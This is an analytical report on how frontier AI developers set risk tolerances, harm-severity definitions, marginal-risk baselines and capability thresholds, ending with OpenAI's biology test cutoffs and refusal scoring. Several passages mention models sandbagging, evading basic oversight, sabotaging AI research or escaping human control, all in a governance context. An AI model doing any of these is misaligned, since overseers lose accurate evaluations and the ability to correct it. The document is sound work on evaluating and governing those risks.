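A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly, as the HSE's tolerability bands do. For example, a developer might decide that its AI model must not raise the annual chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. To check whether it stays within this limit, the developer needs a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modeling as two closely connected tasks: mapping the paths from hazard to harm, and estimating how likely and severe each one is.

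Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in such limits. Because the limit applies to the harm itself, a developer is less likely to waste effort on capabilities that turn out to be harmless. The developer can also measure biological and cybersecurity risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Like any threshold set in advance, the limit is harder to relax once the results are known.

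Even so, they do not want risk thresholds to decide releases, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They would instead use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first choose how much risk is acceptable and build risk models for the main scenarios. It would then set its capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. Testers would compare each new model with the capability threshold, so nobody would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe again just before launch. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes the related proposal that companies sort systems into tiers by expected harm and choose the response to each tier in advance.

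Koessler and colleagues also allow risk estimates a small direct role. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold unchanged despite the estimate if it had good reason to distrust the figures.

If a risk estimate is too poor to decide a release, using it to set the threshold that decides releases does not remove its error. Setting the threshold early does give the company time to publish its assumptions, hear from critics and correct mistakes before a finished model is waiting. That is the only benefit to expect until the estimates improve, and improving them is difficult because neither companies nor governments have all the information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about terrorists and weak points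 in society.

Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk into steps and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily steer the total. But because the estimates are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If all five estimates were half the true value, the total would be too low by a factor of 32.

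Others object that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues accept the difficulty and reply that whoever sets the limit must specify which harms count. For instance, a limit might include attacks by people who misuse the model but exclude harm to workers it displaces.

The limit also has to specify a period and a set of scenarios, and both affect how strict it should be. A company using a 12-month period would overlook a weapons project that takes three years. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the sum of the old limits. A developer that set a separate limit for each of its threat models could therefore accept much more total risk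 than any one limit suggested.

Then someone has to choose the number. Regulators in other industries disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. They argue that companies already make such choices implicitly each time they release a model, in response to the complaint that the choices are too contentious.

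### How severe the harm must be

Most frameworks leave out the probability and describe only how bad an outcome must be to count. The definitions in use differ enormously.

| Definition | People | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
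| xAI, misuse threshold (2025) | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No figure | No figure |

Anthropic uses the phrase in its plain meaning, for the most extreme outcomes. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff between 999 deaths and 1,001, but outsiders cannot tell whether a disaster that killed 5,000 people would qualify.

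SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm, but it also limits which causes count. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The cyberattack mentioned earlier, which closed hospitals and killed 200 people, would therefore count in California if the model carried it out alone, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step.

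OpenAI now works with two of these definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The company kept the much higher threshold for its own Preparedness Framework so that the most serious risks would receive proportionate attention, and it relies on other safety measures for lesser harms.

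A company's definition of severe harm affects which risks it tracks. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The newer document includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

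### Grading developers on risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether twelve developers had stated one. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company's framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, which covered how the company identifies, analyzes, reduces and governs risk. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of grading, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

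Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. On risk tolerance, Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. Almost all the others scored below 10.

The companies were better at describing bad outcomes than at stating how likely those outcomes could be before the risk became unacceptable. Meta earned 75 per cent for its descriptions, which include widespread economic damage through fraud and scams. Google DeepMind earned 10 per cent because it did not define its phrase "heightened risk of severe harm". No company stated a risk tolerance that combined severity with probability. OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Magic each got 10 per cent for coming somewhat close, and hardly any company explained how it would choose a tolerance.

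These grades assess documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI-led proposal modeled on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues describe them as aspirational. SaferAI had also helped write one of the frameworks it graded, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall. The graded version of Anthropic's policy is no longer in force. The low scores show that an outsider could not compare a developer's thresholds with the risk it considers acceptable, because the developer had not stated that risk. They do not show that developers accept high risks.

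OpenAI has since moved slightly in this direction. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But in explaining how it decides whether to accept a risk, it refers only to "acceptable levels" and gives no figure.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how a tolerance would turn into a capability threshold, and how much would depend on the inputs. Suppose that 200 people in the world have the skill and the wish to carry out a certain biological attack. Each year 5 per cent of them try, and 0.2 per cent of attempts succeed. The annual risk is then:

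200 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.02, or about 2 per cent

Suppose also that society will tolerate one added percentage point of risk from a new AI model, for a total of 3 per cent. There are ten attempts a year, so the model may raise the success rate to:

0.03 / (200 × 0.05) = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

The capability threshold is therefore the point at which help from the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

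Now suppose that another analyst believes there are 400 such people. They would make 20 attempts a year, and the risk without the model would be 4 per cent. One added point makes 5 per cent, and the limit on the success rate falls to:

0.05 / (400 × 0.05) = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

A model that raised the success rate to 0.28 per cent would pass under the first analyst's estimate and fail under the second's, although the two agree about the model and how much risk to tolerate. The permitted increase is the tolerated risk divided by the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts halves it.

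Ten years without an attack would do little to settle their argument, because the probability of that happening would be about 82 per cent if the first analyst were right and 66 per cent if the second were. Intelligence agencies might know more, but a developer usually cannot see their files.

Other inputs are just as open to dispute. The calculation assumes that the model does not change the number of attempts, but people who expect to succeed may be more willing to try. If the share of people who try rose from 5 to 7.5 per cent, that would use up the whole allowance even if the model gave no practical help. The success rate is also very hard to measure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, a trial would need roughly 39,000 attempts with the model and as many without it. A developer would therefore have to rely on expert judgment and on tests of easier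 intermediate steps.

The largest disagreement could be over the tolerance. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, one percentage point is 10,000 times the most lenient frequency in the range that Koessler and colleagues report. With a limit of one in a million, the model could raise the success rate only from 0.2 to 0.20001 per cent, which in effect forbids any help. Those frequencies come from industries such as the transport of dangerous goods, and a society might accept more risk from a technology that also helps to cure diseases. Better data on terrorists would not settle how much more, because that depends on values.

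### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The tolerance in the example applies to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Developers have good reason to think in these terms, because a model that repeats what is in any library adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. But they disagree about whether the baseline should be a world without modern AI or one that already contains their rivals' models.

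*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the alternatives pre-AI and post-AI baselines, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The difference can be large. In the worked example, the first model is allowed to raise the success rate from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. If the next developer measures from 0.3 per cent, its model is allowed to raise the rate to 0.4 per cent. After five such models the rate is 0.7 per cent and the annual risk is about 7 per cent, though each developer has added only the one percentage point of annual risk that society tolerates. Measured from the pre-AI baseline, the second model would already have exceeded the limit.

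The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but it also sees problems with a fixed baseline. A developer that kept to one could fall behind less careful rivals, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. It compares the help a model gives novices in making biological weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so rivals' models cannot raise that threshold. But if a rival releases a model of similar ability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

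The argument for such a clause is that if a terrorist can already use an unprotected model, strong protections on an equally capable one will not stop the attack. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen developers made some comparison of this kind. They doubt that the argument often holds. For it to hold, the terrorist would have to know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. The developer would also have to judge the abilities and safeguards of a rival's model from outside, and developers already have trouble assessing their own models.

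For some harms the argument fails even if the developer judges its rival correctly. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, weakening the safeguards on a second model exposes the second model's users too. If each of two models has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the risk. Williams and colleagues also fear that the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. They note that a regulator would be unlikely to relax its safety rules for an aircraft manufacturer because a competitor had killed more passengers.

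OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which limits how far it can lower them. But if the rival's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI's may still be weak. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase is the stronger protection, though OpenAI has not said how large an increase would be meaningful.

In *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant makes the more basic objection that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risks. The participant argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth to a third of the total. Another disputes the arithmetic with an example of three developers that each have an independent 80 per cent chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2 per cent, and it falls only to 96 per cent if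 one developer withdraws. Each developer could truthfully claim a marginal risk of about 3 percentage points while having an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself.

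## Writing the definition of a dangerous capability

In the worked example above, a model could raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.2 per cent to at most 0.3 per cent. Nobody can measure a change that small, so developers describe their thresholds in words, and assessors judge whether a model fits the description. The wording affects which models need extra safeguards and sometimes whether development has to stop.

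### From a threat model to a sentence

Suppose a developer is worried about a biology graduate who wants to start an epidemic with a known disease. The graduate has plenty to read but little laboratory experience, and nobody to ask when something goes wrong. A patient, knowledgeable chatbot might fill that gap. The developer could turn this threat model into a definition:

*The model can help a person with a biology degree to make and release a known agent that could kill thousands, when that person would probably fail with the search engines and textbooks of 2021.*

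The definition has four parts: an actor (the graduate), the help (enough to make and release the agent), the harm (thousands of deaths) and a comparison case (the tools of 2021). Leaving one out usually makes the definition too broad. Without the actor, it would cover a model that saves a virology professor a few hours of work. Without the harm, it would cover help with making nearly harmless agents. Without the comparison case, it might cover help that the graduate could already get from a good library.

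OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, the harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. People must not have been able to cause it in the same way with older tools, such as those of 2021. OpenAI must also be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the danger. This last criterion prevents thresholds that nobody could apply, but it can also exclude large dangers that are hard to test. OpenAI puts capabilities that fail any of the criteria on a separate research list, which includes help with nuclear and radiological weapons, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use.

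### Biological thresholds compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have two thresholds for biological weapons. All six thresholds also cover chemical weapons, at least in part, and Google's cover radiological and nuclear weapons too.

| Threshold | Actor | Help | Harm | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Serious potential for catastrophe | None stated |
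| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist, from design to use | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | A novice with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help to create a known threat | No scale stated | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enables the expert to develop a new threat, or makes a known or new one by itself | For the expert's threat, comparable to the most dangerous class of agents on a US government list | None stated |
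| Google, tracked | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Significant but not severe | A world without generative AI |
| Google, critical | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Severe | A world without generative AI |

The same model could meet some of these thresholds but not others. Suppose a model helps a chemistry graduate make a known poison capable of killing about 50 people. It seems to reach OpenAI's High level, because that definition has no minimum death toll. It probably falls short of Anthropic's threshold, because 50 deaths are hard to call a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. It might reach Google's tracked level but not the critical one. OpenAI might still miss the model if it was good at chemistry but poor at biology, because the company prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemical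 weapons too.

The frameworks differ more on a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could produce a known, regulated biological agent without human help. This model meets the second half of OpenAI's Critical definition, and the 2025 framework requires halting development at that level. Anthropic's higher threshold requires a novel agent, so the model could cross only the lower one, where the company plans to keep or improve its existing protections. Under Google's definitions, the model's classification depends on whether people of modest means could obtain the equipment.

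Conversely, a model that was useful only to a well-funded team of experts could cross Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher thresholds but neither of Google's, which cover only actors with low to medium resources.

### The rewritten threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026. The earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic now asks whether a well-resourced team with the model could do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic says that "well-resourced" could mean millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and that "a small number" could mean hundreds.

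An attack only as bad as COVID-19 now counts, so the new wording covers more models. But it no longer covers a model that gives significant help without replacing a specialist. It is also easier to apply, because an assessor can compare a model with a specialist, whereas "significantly help" provides no point of comparison.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model without a specialist's insight might still help an ordinary team try thousands of mediocre ideas until one worked. Read literally, Anthropic's definition would include this case, since it depends on what the team can accomplish. In practice, the company also looks at whether the model resembles a specialist. When Anthropic decided in September that its model Mythos 5.1 had not crossed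 the threshold, it cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Those are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a specialist, but weaker evidence that a team using it couldn't succeed by trial and error.

### Tracked and critical levels

OpenAI separates its two levels mainly by whether the threat is familiar or new, and Anthropic by the novelty of the weapon and the skill of the people using the model. Google separates its levels by the size of the harm, and its tracked level covers attacks that would be significant but not severe.

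Before releasing a model that has reached either level, Google must judge that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. At the critical level, it also requires a safety case (a structured argument that the release is safe enough) and recommends a minimum security standard for the model's weights. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have only a critical level so far.

A second tier is useful because an attack that kills 30 people deserves some response, even if it does not justify the most demanding one. But the tier also adds another boundary for assessors to dispute. Google's definitions are harder to apply than they look, because the critical level depends on "additional expected harm". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, which depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack. Capability thresholds are practical largely because assessors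 don't have to estimate that number, but under Google's wording they do. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Google's tracked level for misalignment does not involve a human attacker. A model reaches it if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Because the definition itself covers doubt, an assessor who is unsure has to treat the model as having reached the level.

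### OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build functional zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

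Some of these words need little judgment. An exploit is functional if it works, and an assessor can check whether the makers knew about the flaw. Others are much less clear:

- **"Many"** could mean five systems or five hundred. OpenAI also gives no success rate, so a model that breaks into ten systems out of twelve counts the same as one that breaks into ten out of a thousand.
- **"Hardened"** means that the owners have set up a system to resist attack, but systems resist attack to different degrees. At the High level OpenAI refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so "hardened" presumably means something tougher, though the framework sets no standard for either.
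- **"All severity levels"** is odd if taken literally, since a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and no trivial ones would not qualify. OpenAI more likely means that the model's finds must extend to the most dangerous.
- **"Without human intervention"** does not settle whether a person may choose the target, or restart the model when it gets stuck.

Suppose that a model attacks 40 well-defended systems and breaks into six through previously unknown flaws, two of them of the highest severity. An engineer restarts it twice but gives it no advice. One assessor might consider six break-ins many and the restarts harmless, and rate the model Critical. Another might require a success rate above 15 per cent and no restarts, and rate it High. The assessors would agree on the facts, but under the 2025 framework the first rating would halt development, while the second would allow a release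 with safeguards.

OpenAI could replace these words with numbers, such as 20 successes on a fixed list of 50 systems. That would end the argument between the two assessors, but the list would soon go out of date as owners repaired the flaws and installed new software, and developers might train their models on the listed systems. A count would also give a power grid and a photo-sharing site equal weight. Vague words let assessors consider evidence that nobody foresaw, such as a single break-in of extraordinary difficulty. A sensible compromise would be to keep the words and publish several worked cases with OpenAI's ruling on each.

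The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A generous reading of "reasonably hardened" at the High level could therefore leave a company without safeguards against either hackers or its own model.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

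Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research than with any other. The fear is that AI will improve itself faster and faster, until nobody has time to make it safe. The company has to define this threshold by the speed of improvement because there is no attacker or weapon to describe.

In 2025 Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of entry-level researchers. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that its model Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling out that capability required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It replaced the threshold two weeks later and has since revised the new one twice.

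| Version and date (2026) | What crosses the threshold | Normal rate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, 2 April | Models could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
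| 3.4, 8 July | The same two tests | Both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate actually seen without it |

A company would meet the replacement test once models could do all the work of its researchers and research engineers for no more than five times what those staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, the limit would be $5 billion. Anthropic does not explain the factor of five, but it makes sense as a safety margin because the cost of running AI at a given level of capability tends to fall quickly. Google has a similar critical level but requires the models to cost roughly the same as the staff, so a model that could do everything at three times the cost of the staff would meet only Anthropic's test.

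The replacement of human researchers would be a poor warning sign on its own, because research could speed up enormously while people still did a small but essential part of it. METR (2026) made this criticism of the argument in Anthropic's February risk report. The doubling test is meant to catch such cases.

"Doubling" here does not mean twice as much growth. In Anthropic's own example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. Together these give:

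3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in one year

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and growth multiplies from year to year:

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in one year

For any other year, an assessor can calculate the acceleration factor as:

acceleration = log(actual growth) / log(normal growth)

Growth of 40-fold is more than four times the normal 9-fold, but it gives a factor of only about 1.7. In this example, the factor of 1.97 that METR calculated in August would correspond to growth of about 76-fold.

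Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough to double the overall rate of progress. If AI sped up only the work on algorithms, computing power would still grow 3-fold in a year, because chip factories take years to build. Algorithms would then have to become 27 times as efficient in that year to reach 81-fold growth. That is three years of normal progress (3 × 3 × 3), so work on algorithms would have to move three times as fast. Faster researchers also run into other limits, such as waiting for experiments to finish. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of one of Anthropic's assessments, notes that a roughly 4-fold gain in productivity does not double progress.

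Even productivity is hard to measure. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates their true productivity gain. An assessor who treated the eightfold figure as the true gain might conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold long before its overall progress doubled.

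OpenAI set its self-improvement thresholds at different speeds from Anthropic's. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This measures productivity, which Anthropic specifically rejected as a measure for its own threshold. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is for the company to make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. A company progressing at three times its normal speed would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet this condition.

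The difference is less strange if Anthropic's threshold is an early warning, as the company called it in the August risk report that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic is most concerned about growth of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold in a year. Five times the normal speed, sustained for a year, would produce about 59,000-fold growth (9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9), which is within that range.

### Faster research with no faster progress

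The July revision dealt with a case that the April wording had handled badly. AI might speed up research a great deal while other things, such as a chip shortage or the easiest ideas running out, slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed the same.

Suppose progress has always been 9-fold a year, but this year it would have dropped to 3-fold without AI. With help from AI, it stays at 9-fold. That is double the rate there would have been without AI, because 9-fold growth is two years' worth of 3-fold growth, but it is no faster than in earlier years. This would have met the main condition for doubling under the April wording. It does not under the July wording, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly.

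Anthropic explains that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. If other causes keep slowing progress enough to cancel out the help from AI, the company sees a strong case for expecting steady progress to continue. Another argument for the change is practical. A company's past progress is on record, but nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. People outside the company also have to adapt to the actual pace of progress.

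But chips could become plentiful again the next year. Normal growth would then return to 9-fold, and AI that still doubled the rate would raise it to 81-fold. The company would have gone from no acceleration to the full threshold in a year, even though the AI responsible had been there all along. An early warning should come before progress accelerates, because security against the best-equipped attackers takes a long time to build.

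The policy offers two partial remedies. First, Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so a company that foresaw the end of the chip shortage could act before the jump. Second, a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies regardless of the pace of research. If models did nine-tenths of the research, they would have many chances to sabotage it even at the normal pace.

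The first remedy was weakened in July. The April wording required only that a continuing trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but now this must seem "likely". An assessor who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of the shortage ending might have acted under the old wording but probably could not under the new one. A better solution might be to add a lower threshold for the share of research that depends on AI, with less demanding precautions. Anthropic suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but has not set any.

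Timing also affects how much people trust a revision. The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date for which the August risk report assessed the company. Mowshowitz finds the new definition harder to follow but acceptable. He still thinks companies should need much better reasons than they now do to change a threshold when a model may be about to cross it, and should sometimes keep to a rule they have come to think foolish, even when it has real drawbacks.

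### Checking a definition before using it

A company can easily check whether two assessors would apply its definition the same way by describing several imaginary models and asking two people to judge separately whether each one meets the definition. Where they disagree, the company can add a number or an example, or name the person who will decide. This would catch ambiguities that are easy to miss on a first reading. For example, Google's critical level for automated research applies to a model that can do the work of "any team" of its AI capabilities researchers. That could mean every such team or just one, and a model might automate a small team years before it could automate them all.

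**Is the comparison case dated?** OpenAI uses 2021 for biological weapons and 2024 for research, and Anthropic gives 2023 as an example for novel weapons. The first version of Anthropic's doubling test used the years 2018 to 2024, but the current one refers to progress without "significant" contributions from AI, and people may disagree about when those began. An assessor who thinks they began early will leave out some recent, fast years and might calculate a normal rate of 7-fold, while one who includes those years might get 9-fold. If progress then reached 60-fold, the first would calculate an acceleration of 2.1 and the second 1.9, on opposite sides of the threshold of 2.

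Even with a cutoff date, volunteers restricted to the tools of 2021 will still remember what they have learned from newer ones. That knowledge could improve the comparison group's results and make the model's help look smaller than it is.

**Can anyone test it before the harm occurs?** Google's other critical level for research requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and has made progress substantially faster, so some of the feared acceleration has already happened by the time the level is reached. OpenAI uses both a measure of past speed, which it labels a lagging indicator, and a leading indicator, which is a research agent with superhuman ability. The leading indicator is harder to define but possible to test in advance. For biological weapons, assessors have to rely on stand-in tasks and expert opinion. In its independent review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1,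 MCNAIR notes that the novel-weapons decision depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations by people.

A definition can pass all these checks and still be a poor one. California's compute threshold would pass easily, because any two assessors can count the operations used to train a model and get the same total, but it doesn't describe anything dangerous.

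## Turning the definition into test scores

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help to create a known threat. OpenAI cannot test this directly, so it tests skills that such help would require. For each test it chooses a score, which it calls an indicative threshold. Reaching the score is a sign of dangerous capability, but not proof.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, includes the tests, the cutoffs and the results. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad set of evaluations, so the problems with its tests probably affect other developers at least as much.

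### Four tests for the High level

OpenAI assumes that laboratory work is one of a novice's main obstacles. A novice can find a protocol (the written instructions for an experiment) but may not know why a step failed or notice that something looks wrong. Such knowledge is called tacit because experts learn it through practice and seldom write it down. All four tests cover troubleshooting or tacit knowledge.

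| Test | Questions | Expert comparison | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, choose every true statement | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 108, short written answers | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60, multiple choice | Most common expert answer | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
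| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short written answers | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The virology test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A test-taker earns credit only by picking every true statement and no false one, which helps explain why the virologists averaged 22.1 per cent.

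To make ProtocolQA, the research organization FutureHouse put serious errors into well-known published protocols. The model reads the protocol and the failed result, then suggests a fix. OpenAI turned the original multiple-choice questions into written ones, which made them harder. Human experts scored 79 per cent on the multiple-choice version, according to xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025). On OpenAI's version, the 80th percentile score among scientists was 54 per cent. The two groups of experts were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the format, so a developer can't use an expert score from one version of a test for another.

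OpenAI built the tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. To answer some of its questions, a person would need to have tried the procedure or to track down the scientists who wrote the relevant papers. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out protocols they had used in their own laboratories and added realistic mistakes.

OpenAI counts Astra as above the cutoff on three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treats the model as High. The exception, ProtocolQA, is surprising because that test has the most obvious errors and the best-known protocols.

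That low score would be reassuring only if ProtocolQA were easier than helping a novice make a weapon, because a model that fails a hard test may still succeed at an easier task. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post about an earlier model, questions whether ProtocolQA is clearly the easier task. It may not be, since a novice who can repeat a failed experiment might benefit a great deal from an adviser that finds two of every five mistakes.

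### The 80th percentile

Three of the cutoffs are set at the 80th percentile of the experts tested, meaning that about four in five of them scored no higher. OpenAI gives no reason for this choice in the biology section. One plausible reason is that a model that troubleshoots better than most specialists would give novices a kind of help that used to be scarce. The average expert's score would be a lower standard, and the best expert's score might depend on one person having a good day.

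Astra's virology score of 55.78 per cent is far above both the average and the 80th percentile, so the choice between them does not affect the result. The choice would matter for a model that scored 25 per cent, which is above the average but below the 80th percentile.

The cutoff also depends on which experts took part. TroubleshootingBench had only 12, so its cutoff is close to the third-best score, and replacing one or two of the experts could have moved it noticeably. Even if OpenAI had drawn the 12 at random from the whole profession, there would have been about a 7 per cent chance that none were in the top fifth (0.8^12).

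Test conditions also affect the experts' scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts taking the virology test had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. At work, virologists can consult colleagues and spend longer on a problem. The test therefore probably understates what experts can do, which makes the cutoff lower and more cautious.

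The larger assumption is that an expert's score is evidence of where danger begins. Nobody has measured how the harm differs between a model that scores 30 per cent and one that scores 32. A model that is worse than most virologists but answers as many questions as a novice has, at any hour, could still be more useful to that novice than a virologist they can't reach. Someone who keeps contaminating the samples might get little help even from a model that is better than every virologist.

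The 80 per cent cutoff for tacit knowledge is the score an imaginary candidate would get by always giving the experts' most common answer, not the 80th percentile. If 40 per cent of experts choose the right answer to a question and the rest split evenly among the three wrong ones, the candidate gets it right even though most of the experts got it wrong. A group's most common answer is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so this cutoff is probably harder for a model to reach than the average expert's score.

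Some developers also compare a new model with existing ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Meta's model scored about as well as human experts on a molecular biology test but below other models. The match with experts deserves attention, but the lower score relative to other models suggests that the model adds little risk. However, this kind of baseline allows risk to rise gradually from one model to the next.

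### How to score a refusal

Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly, or 63 per cent. Sixty questions is a small sample. If they represent a much larger pool of similar questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Astra's score on the whole pool is about 51 to 74 per cent, which is entirely below the cutoff of 80 per cent.

But Astra also refused, or only partly answered, another 16 questions. OpenAI trains its models to hold back on some dangerous topics, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model can answer, and a user who got around the training might get the answer. OpenAI therefore counts these responses as correct, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent, with an interval of about 80 to 95 per cent. This scoring rule alone moves Astra across the threshold.

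SecureBio used another rule for its own tests of Astra and left refusals out altogether. Zhang and colleagues gave models zero for refusals on one of their tests. For the tacit-knowledge test, the three rules give these results:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | Position against the 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38 / 60 | 63% | Below |
| Left out | 38 / 44 | 86% | Above |
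| Correct | 54 / 60 | 90% | Above |

Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80 per cent, so it would have had to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. Random guessing would have got about 4 of them right. If Astra had answered them as accurately as the other questions, it would have got about 14. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, although the refused questions may have been harder.

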